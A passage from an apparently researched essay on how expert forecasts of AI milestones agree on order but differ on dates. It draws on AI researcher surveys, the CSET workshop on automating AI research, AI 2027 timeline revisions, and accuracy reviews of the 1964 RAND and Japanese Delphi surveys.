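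Whatever the cause, the effect spreads to other events. In the 2023 chart, machines outperform people at every task before they can replace surgeons or AI researchers. A writer who copied the chart into a timeline would describe an impossible future, and the mistake is easy to miss because each date is reasonable by itself.

The 69-year gap is also longer than the gap between almost any two milestones on the list. If rewording a question can move a date that far, the order of two group dates means little unless the same people answered both questions in the same form. The list of jobs meets this condition, as do comparisons within one expert's answers, but a chart that mixes tasks, jobs and "everything" does not. Matching the wording won't make the dates agree, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who use the same data and definition still reach very different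 conclusions about when AI will arrive.

### When the definitions supply the order

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about levels of AI instead of separate achievements. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete answers. For each level, participants estimated how many years it would take before AI could do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do. Many specialised systems could share the work at the "narrow" levels, while a single system had to do all of it at the "broad" levels.

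| Share of paid tasks | Median wait for a 50% chance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 10 years | 22 years |
| 90%, narrow | 25 years | 65 years |
| 90%, broad | 32.5 years | 61 years |
| 99%, narrow | 50 years | 78 years |
| 99%, broad | 50 years | 106 years |

The medians rise in order largely because the definitions of the five levels require it. AI can't do 90 percent of tasks before it does 50 percent, and if one broad system can do 90 percent, AI systems as a whole can do at least that much. The definitions settle the order of nine of the ten pairs of levels. For the remaining pair, both the median and average forecasts have one broad system doing 90 percent of tasks about 17 years before a collection of systems does 99 percent.

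The organisers also presented the levels in ascending order, from 50 to 99 percent, which made it even easier to give dates in order.

Even so, the averages put one of the nine settled pairs in the wrong order, with 90 percent narrow coming four years after 90 percent broad. A few very large answers may be responsible, and the treatment of "never" may have contributed. Eight people said the broad system would never exist, and six said the same of the narrow ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't include these answers in the averages, so the average for the broad system, the harder level, left out more of the most pessimistic answers.

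The survey is more informative about dates than about order. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two more general conferences, and the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts. This disagreement about dates fits the claim that experts agree more on order. However, the agreement on order came from the questionnaire, because its questions had a nearly fixed order.

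### The expert panel since 2025

The AI researcher surveys mostly had new respondents each time. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people's 2016 and 2019 forecasts for machines that outperform people at every task, and the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. But the change wasn't statistically significant, and no more than ten people dated any one milestone both times, which is too few to show whether individuals keep the same order when they change their dates.

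A newer project could do better because it surveys a standing panel every month, so its organisers can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

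The eighth round, in April and May 2026, included questions on when AGI would arrive and what would help or block it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the organisers also asked about METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, and repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, they asked about AI's role in developing better AI and about technology companies' hiring and value.

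Most of these questions are about how much or how soon. The one about what could block AGI is closest to a question about order, because an obstacle may be a missing precondition. If most of the panel named the same obstacle, they would agree that somebody has to remove it before AGI, even if they disagreed about the year.

In a summary of the early results, posted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. As in 1964, this doesn't show whether they expect the effects in the same order. Wording has caused trouble here too, and the institute revised its report and the post after a reader found an error in how it had handled a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

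Superforecasters and experts may disagree about how events depend on one another as well as how soon they will happen. In the institute's 2025 study with METR, superforecasters thought a speed-up in AI progress was much more likely if AI could beat people at month-long research projects, but the same assumption hardly changed the experts' median. Asking both groups whether the speed-up could happen before AI reached that ability would help show whether they disagree about the order.

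### Which kinds of order draw agreement

Experts agree on order more than on dates mainly when milestones are far apart. Their dates for a single milestone often differ by a factor of five or more, yet different groups of experts usually agree on the order of milestones dated at least ten years apart. Agreement is weaker for milestones five to ten years apart and depends on how the analyst combines the answers. For milestones less than five years apart, agreement is often no better than chance.

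Experts seem to agree somewhat more on the order of related events than on that of unrelated ones. Europeans and North Americans agreed completely on the order in which machines would replace four kinds of worker, but four jobs are a small sample, and most of them were far apart in time. Experts should agree completely on the order of steps when it follows from a definition, and if they don't, the survey or the averaging may be at fault. An order that depends on comparing differently worded questions deserves very little trust.

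There is little support so far for the stronger claim that experts share a detailed sequence and disagree mainly about its speed. Their agreement on widely spaced milestones could come entirely from the spacing. Testing this would require several dates from each expert, and in the 2023 survey each person dated only four of 39 milestones. The survey's questions about jobs are more promising. 774 people took the part that covered truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons, AI researchers and all workers. With their individual answers, an analyst could rank the four jobs for each person, then shuffle each job's dates among people and check whether the real answers agree on order more than the shuffled ones.

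## Why do experts give different dates for the same sequence?

A survey usually records a date without the reasoning behind it. To find out why dates differ, someone has to bring together people who disagree and ask them to explain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, did this in July 2025 at a closed, day-and-a-half workshop on automating AI research, or using AI to build better AI. The participants were AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the findings.

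Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected AI to take over most AI research quickly and become very advanced, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

### A ladder of research tasks

Toner and colleagues arranged the work of AI research as a ladder, roughly in order of how hard each part looks to automate.

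| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters, designing chips |
| 2. Experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering data, analysing them |
| 3. Ideas | Proposing experiments, identifying what to learn from them |
| 4. Strategy | Choosing a direction, setting priorities, coordinating the work |

The ladder is their own synthesis, which they used to organise possible tests of AI systems. They report no vote on the order of the rungs, so the order isn't a measured consensus. They also note that the rungs overlap, because designing a new software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment.

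Earlier interviews support part of this order. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They agreed much less about the pace. Two expected that within five years AI agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

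The two sources differ on order as well as dates, because they place the analysis of results differently. Owen's researchers thought it was among the hardest tasks to automate, because it takes deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations. Toner and colleagues put analysis on the second rung and only the lessons drawn from it on the third. They cite Owen's categories, but treat designing experiments as work for scientists and analysing results as work for engineers. In Owen's scheme, "designing experiments" includes writing and debugging code, which the researchers thought was among the easiest work to automate. Two people could therefore both predict "experiments before ideas" while having different tasks in mind.

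### Four ways up the ladder

The workshop report describes four models of how automation might go. In the first, the "explosion", AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI might make research 20 percent faster at first, and later 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster. Some tasks may be hard to automate initially, but progress is so fast that AI can soon do them too.

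In the "fizzle", AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the extra research doesn't improve AI enough to keep the cycle going, so capabilities level off fairly early.

The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

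1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 percent of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole speeds up 4.8 times. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this to just under 5. The 20 percent that humans still do limits the speedup, so someone who holds this view mainly wants to know whether AI will remain unable to do some tasks.

In the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very quickly, but people stay central to it.

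The invented dates below show how each model could affect the same ladder. Each date refers to the start of the year unless noted.

| Model | Engineering | Experiments | Ideas | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | Mid-2030 |
| Fizzle | 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2041, if ever |
| Amdahl's law | 2027 | 2029 | Never | Never |
| Expanding pie | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035, but people have moved on to new tasks |

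People holding these four views would all put lower rungs before higher ones, so their rankings would show almost no disagreement. They also agree on every date up to 2029.

In the explosion row, each gap is half as long as the one before: 24 months, then 12, then 6. Even if the ladder had a hundred more rungs, getting from the first to the last would take less than four years, because 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on never reaches 48 months. In the fizzle row, each gap is twice as long as the one before. A difference in overall speed couldn't alone produce both rows, because it would multiply every gap by the same factor.

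### Evidence that both sides can absorb

If the models give the same dates for the first few years, evidence from those years can't do much to distinguish them. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence, because each side can explain an unwelcome result as temporary.

For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could reply that the models only needed better software tools and would then catch up quickly. Those who expected fast progress could also point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Those who expected slow progress could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle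 sooner.

These replies aren't necessarily stubborn. Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching the first rung by 2027 on the fast view and a 75 percent chance on the slow view. If AI does reach it by then, somebody who thought the fast view had a 20 percent chance of being right should raise that to only about 23 percent, because the result was likely on either view.

Participants still wanted better indicators. Toner and colleagues don't assign particular indicators to particular models, but several of their suggestions match up fairly well.

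| What to watch | What it could help settle |
|---|---|
| The time AI takes to get from each rung to the next | Whether the gaps are shrinking, as in the explosion, or growing, as in the fizzle |
| Performance on "messy" tasks, with vague goals and no clear measure of success | Whether some of the work stays out of AI's reach, as in the Amdahl's law model |
| New kinds of work that human researchers take on | Whether the pie is expanding |
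| How much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job | How soon AI built for AI research could affect other fields |

They marked three indicators as both especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, how fast training methods improve, and researchers' own impressions. They gave neither mark to the new kinds of human work, although these are the most direct test of the expanding pie.

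Each indicator has weaknesses. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two rungs, so there may be little data on those rungs until shortly before AI reaches them. Researchers' impressions can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues' 2026 review for RAND cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Companies hold most of the useful data and choose what to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure is useful for judging progress on the first rung but is little help in judging ideas or strategy.

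### What two opposed groups agreed on

The workshop included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued for a very different future. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as transformative, but not a separate species of superintelligent being. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

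Carlini then brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Asterisk published in November 2025. Its central term is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

Both groups expected AI to remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They thought automating part of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. In effect, both applied Amdahl's law to the near future but disagreed about whether the last bottlenecks would disappear.

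They also agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, but for different reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely", since they thought 2027 was plausible, though earlier than their median dates. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI anytime soon, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. All five would have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 2029.

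Beyond that, they differed widely. Kokotajlo's group expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already included a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. Averaging their dates would produce a year that neither group has reason to expect.

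Narayanan and Kapoor said they would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### Dates that moved in both directions

The joint essay also includes the latest median dates for strong AGI from three of the people behind *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
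| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three dates moved later, and the gap between the earliest and latest grew from three years to five. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, its own date of 2027 for superhuman AI was earlier than any of their medians. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that median was 2027 in January 2024 and had moved to 2028 by February 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues later wrote in a note added to the scenario that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

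The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland were now forecasting an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both changed their dates because they decided that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered his standard for an automated coder, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

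The largest revision followed a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

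Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given an even chance of reaching it before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "TED-AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

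The sequence stayed the same through all these revisions: an automated coder, a superhuman researcher, TED-AI, then superintelligence. But the definitions largely determine this order, since a TED-AI, which matches the best experts at virtually everything, can presumably also write code and do research. The stable order is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters have found the right path.

Some evidence even goes against the usual order. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead noted early test results suggesting that a current model already matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. The forecasters didn't think AI had yet reached the automated coder stage, so AI may be advancing through the third stage before finishing the first. However, the tests covered only tasks with checkable answers, and Narayanan says his own research found that AI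 agents still lack creativity and judgement in open-ended work.

### One study, several conclusions

The response to the METR study is a good test of CSET's prediction, because CSET had recommended the pace of AI research as one of its indicators. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

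Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were drawing too much from them. Tadepalli saw the study as evidence about automating AI research, with no bearing on the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. People who give late dates usually expect the obstacle at that step, for example because AI needs data from fields outside AI research.

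Narayanan responded similarly to a chart of Anthropic's own automation data. He distinguished between delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and building AI that improves itself. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even if AI does every task that anyone can define.

So the new evidence moved the dates of people who already thought automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence, but gave people who doubted that link much less reason to move theirs. The lack of a visible bottleneck doesn't settle the matter either. Toner and colleagues had warned that an unseen bottleneck may not exist, or may not have taken effect yet.

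### Five reasons for different dates

Sarma and colleagues concluded that unclear definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. Their review synthesises other people's work, and language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction. The three main disputes it identifies are whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI would then improve, and how fast it would change the economy. The review, the CSET workshop and the forecasters' revisions together suggest five separate causes of disagreement.

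**Definitions.** Experts may be dating different stages of the same development, such as when a capability first exists inside one company, when it comes into wide use, or when it affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The surveys of AI researchers found that the wording of a question can also move dates by decades. Even close colleagues can answer different questions without noticing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. Since August, they have given dates for development as fast as is technically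 feasible, which aren't strictly comparable with their earlier dates.

**Rates of progress.** The August update includes a simple model that makes this cause easy to see. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The model assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. That gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. Here is how the assumed doubling time changes the date:

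| Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 5 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | Mid-2029 |

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he trusted colleagues who felt progress was slower. Two people who agree on everything else could still give dates more than a year and a half apart because of this number. The extrapolation method also affects the date. In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating to a superhuman AI researcher and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

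Experts can give different dates for the same sequence because they disagree about **the length of the gaps** between events. Suppose two people each see a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. One thinks that if this happens, there is an 80 percent chance of TED-AI by the same deadline, and the other thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Their overall chances of TED-AI by then are 48 percent and 6 percent, even though they agree about the first step.

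Forecasters treat the gaps between stages separately from the starting date. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland made his date for an automated coder later than the shared model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. He then made the following stages faster than the model's, because AI might also speed up chip design and production. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. By contrast, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace and stretched its final year evenly, to about a year and a half. That is reasonable only if the cause of the delay affects every stage equally.

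Experts may give different dates because they disagree about how long adoption takes after invention. Electric power reached American factories two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and doubt that early evidence can show which is the better guide to AI adoption. If AI has little measurable effect on the economy, one side can say that adoption is slow, and the other can say that electricity also had little effect at first.

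Toner and colleagues add a technical reason for delay. An AI that is excellent at AI research may need a lot of new data to learn another job, or may have to run slow physical experiments that each depend on the last. Large effects outside companies would then lag behind automated research inside them, which could give governments time to respond. Some participants expected almost no lag, because they thought an AI that good at research would be good at most other things.

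Experts' dates differ partly because they disagree about whether some steps happen at all. Some researchers think that current methods can neither lead to AGI nor invent the methods that would. They think people must first make a scientific breakthrough that isn't on other experts' lists. Sarma and colleagues associate the belief that current methods are enough with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the most sceptical view with the 2050s or later.

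Doubt about whether something will happen can look like disagreement about when. Suppose two experts think that if strong AGI arrives, it is equally likely to do so at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2043. The first is sure it will arrive, and so puts the chance of arrival by the start of 2035 at 50 percent. The second thinks there is a 40 percent chance it never will, and so doesn't reach 50 percent until 2040, when five-sixths of the period has passed. Their dates differ by five years, although they agree on when AGI would arrive if it does.

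### Does the same order hide a different mechanism?

Kokotajlo's group expects companies to automate AI research, build strong AGI as a result and then spread it through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can't build strong AGI in the laboratory because it requires a feedback loop with the real world, so some real-world use has to come first. The two groups might put milestones inside an AI company in the same order, but they disagree about the order once the list includes events outside the company.

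Sarma and colleagues describe a similar split over how fast AI will improve. People who expect gradual improvement think that weaker AI will transform the world before full AGI arrives. Those who expect rapid improvement put these events in the opposite order, because they think AI could advance rapidly inside laboratories before the economy has changed much.

"Same order, different dates" is therefore a fair description of the milestones within AI research, where the definitions largely determine the order. Even there, agreement on the sequence can hide disagreement about why one step leads to the next. Most of the eight researchers Owen interviewed thought that AI able to carry out well-defined experiments and fix bugs would speed up their work a great deal. But one argued that writing the code yourself, and noticing every decision along the way, is part of what makes good research possible.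 That researcher also expected coding to come first, but had doubts about how much would follow from it.

Experts can even agree on the order and the dates while disagreeing about the mechanism. Suppose two experts expect automated AI research in 2029 and strong AGI in 2034. One thinks it will take those five years to build more data centres, and the other thinks it will take AI that long to learn from millions of real workplaces. A Delphi survey would record perfect agreement. If governments then banned the use of advanced AI outside laboratories in 2029 but let companies continue their research, the first expert might keep the date of 2034, while the second might change it to 2050 or "never".

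## How well have expert dates and sequences matched events?

Experts can all agree and still be wrong, so evaluators have to compare their forecasts with what happened, scoring the dates and the order of events separately.

The dates in RAND's 1964 study were those by which the panels gave each event a 50% chance of happening, so even with perfect judgement, about half of the events should have come later. One late event is therefore little evidence of poor judgement, and a fair assessment covers the whole list, including the events that never happened.

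### The 1964 forecasts sixty years later

Gordon and Helmer didn't print a median date for every event, but their charts list events in date order, so neighbouring events with known dates narrow the range for a missing median.

| Event | Panel's median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | Between 1968 and 1970 | July 1969 |
| Automated language translators | Between 1971 and 1975 | Rough systems around 1970, fluent ones in the 2010s |
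| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Gradual improvement with no clear date |
| Implanted artificial organs | Between 1975 and 1983 | First permanent artificial heart in 1982 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | The 2020s at the earliest |
| Rocket propellant manufactured on the Moon | 1990 | Not yet |

The Moon landing was the easiest of these events to predict, because President Kennedy had already promised it by the end of the 1960s. The fusion forecast is the clearest miss, since no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, but the facility used far more energy than the target released.

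The forecast for translators is harder to score. The US Air Force was using a rough machine translation system by about 1970, and Google made its free translator much more fluent with neural networks in 2016. A judge could call the forecast accurate or 40 years too early, depending on how good the translation has to be. Weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, so the date they became "reliable" depends on the reader's standard.

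Some events followed the predicted order. The Moon landing came first, and artificial organs came before fusion. But the science panel expected fusion power earlier than the automation panel expected the clever machine, and the machine has arrived while fusion power has not.

The automation panel gave a good date for one development but put it in the wrong order. Its median date for people receiving newspapers electronically and printing them at home was somewhere between 1990 and 2010, and people could do this from the mid-1990s. However, the panel expected a machine to score above 150 on IQ tests first, and that happened decades later.

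The space chart provides a better test of order because its events belong to one programme. The panel expected these six in this sequence:

1. People land on the Moon.
2. People fly past Mars and Venus.
3. People live on a permanent Moon base.
4. People land on Mars.
5. A probe leaves the solar system.
6. A spacecraft flies past Pluto.

The first of the six events, the Moon landing, happened in 1969. Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012, and New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015. Nobody has done the other three. Six events make 15 pairs, and the order is known for the 12 pairs in which at least one event has happened. The panel ordered six of those 12 correctly. Five of the correct pairs only required placing the Moon landing before the other events.

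Even this score depends on the wording. The chart lists the event only as "Pluto fly-by", but Gordon and Helmer's description of the year 2100 mentions crewed flights past Pluto. If the panel meant a crewed flight, that event hasn't happened either, and the score is six right out of nine.

The six events were hand-picked from a chart of 48, so the score is weak evidence of how the panel did on the rest. The errors arose because the panel expected astronauts to go first, but after the Moon landings the American government cut its spending on them and sent cheaper robots to the outer planets. That decision was a branching point, and it reversed the sequence even though the engineering held no surprises.

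In RAND's own short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translators among the forecasts that came true, but doesn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. Bauman gives an error in years only for the population panel's forecast of 8 billion people by 2100. The world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, so the forecast was about 80 years out, although population is one of the few subjects on the list with good historical data.

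The panel's median date for breeding intelligent animals to do simple work was 2020, so at least half of those who answered thought it had an even chance by then. The median for controlling gravity was later in this century. Bauman also attributes these ideas, two of the strangest, to single experts, and a reader who accepts that will trust the rest of the panel too much.

### Japan's surveys and the 70 percent

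A much larger record comes from Japan, where the government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. The early surveys grew from 644 topics to 1,149, and between 1,300 and 2,500 people answered each survey. The experts estimated when developments in fields from medicine to mining would happen, looking up to 30 years ahead.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how twelve expert panels later rated each topic in the first five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. A topic counted as partly realised if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view. By this rule, about 70 percent of the topics were at least partly realised.

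*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所, 2011) of how many forecasts came true, gives a less favorable breakdown of the results roughly 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

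According to Yokoo, the experts normally expected a topic to come true 15 to 20 years after the survey, so most topics were due by the time of these assessments. The experts were far too optimistic about dates if only full realisation counts, but they did fairly well if partial realisation counts too. The difference is large because partially realised topics, shown in the middle column, make up more than half of the topics in every survey except the first.

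Some of the marks in that column are generous. One topic in the 1992 survey was balancing the Earth's heat budget by using natural energy and producing less heat, which was expected in 2016. The assessors marked it as partly realised by the end of 2009 and listed it among the developments that came more than five years early.

The rule was harsh on other forecasts, such as the experts' expectation that an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, would reach almost every country by 2004. This forecast counts as unrealised because another technology overtook ISDN, though people got the worldwide connections they wanted through the internet. Assessors attributed about 30 percent of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to the arrival of an alternative.

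The fall in full realisation from 28 to 10 percent may reflect a change in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. The Institute for Future Engineering found that later surveys contained more topics about a technology coming into widespread use. Assessors find "widespread" hard to judge and often mark such topics as partially realised.

A later assessment, the institute's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (未来工学研究所, 2023), also found that about 70 percent of topics had been at least partly realised. Assessors checked 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. They first looked for press releases and news articles, then questioned a network of experts about the doubtful cases, and finally held review meetings. The result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one because the list also included 147 topics from 1992 that earlier assessors had marked as unrealised.

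The 70 percent figure also lacks a clear baseline. The organisers chose topics they thought worth asking about, and the experts expected nearly all of them to happen eventually. Anyone who said "yes" to the whole list would have scored the same 70 percent. The figure therefore reflects the quality of the list as much as the experts' skill in dating it.

None of these assessments tested the dates properly. Yokoo explains that the assessors didn't compare expected years with actual ones because it was often hard to say when something had happened. Topics that the experts expected early were more likely to have come true by the assessment, which is indirect evidence that the broad order had some value. But 20 to 30 percent of the topics they expected after the assessment date had already come at least partly true. In the life sciences, 29 of the 46 later topics in the 1992 survey had done so.

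Scores based on a survey's list of topics don't account for developments missing from that list. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all twelve surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The 2010 organisers dropped the subject just before the rapid progress that began around 2012. A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, but the pattern suggests that organisers choose topics that are already in fashion. In a related criticism, *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* calls the Japanese government's forecasts about the spread of mobile phones and smartphones a major failure.

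### Other assessments

Scores from elsewhere vary widely, largely because assessors used different standards. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey to review their own predictions. Their predictions had been too optimistic, and many of them were disillusioned with the whole project.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76, on a scale up to 1, for forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020. It also reports that 89 percent of them named lines of research that had succeeded or "remain promising". The second standard is very forgiving, because research can remain promising for decades without succeeding, as fusion power has since the 1950s.

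Experts' confidence in their forecasts also needs checking. Herman Kahn, who brought the word "scenario" into planning, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the year 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. An evaluation by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, found that about 45 percent came true. That is a respectable score for forecasts made more than 30 years ahead, but far below the roughly 90 percent they expected.

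The military study's assessors also found that forecasts of information technologies were significantly more accurate than forecasts of physical ones. If experts make different errors for software and for machinery, a timeline that mixes the two is likely to have events in the wrong order, even if the events within each group are ordered correctly.

### Dates that stay the same distance away

The Japanese surveys asked about some topics repeatedly, including a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. In some years, two panels separately forecast when this would be achieved.

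| Survey | Expected year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2010 | 2023, with general use by 2032 | 13 and 22 |

Over 33 years, the expected date slipped by about 33 years. The experts may have been reporting how hard the problem felt, and a hard but solvable problem apparently feels about 15 to 20 years away no matter when experts are asked.

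Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the milestone dates that AI researchers gave in surveys in 2016 and 2022 with what AI had achieved by 2023. The 2016 dates looked excellent, with six milestones arriving earlier than predicted and six later. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good school history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander's judges thought it did.

Nine milestones came earlier than researchers had expected in the 2022 survey, and none came late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10 percent chance of such an early arrival. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave a date of 2027 for poker, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019.

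Alexander's explanation is that the researchers gave much the same waiting times in both surveys: about three years for things that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and 50 for hard ones. Over the six years between surveys, the typical date shifted later by three years. It would not have moved if the researchers had been forecasting a fixed calendar year and had learned nothing new, and it would have moved by six years if they had simply repeated their waiting times. The good score for 2016 may therefore have been partly luck.

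If experts sort tasks into easy, medium and hard by how they sound, that would also explain why the order of milestones can look stable from one survey to the next. A new group of experts would sort the tasks in much the same way. Their agreement would reflect a shared impression of difficulty, whether or not the same tasks are difficult for AI.

### Mathematics and laundry

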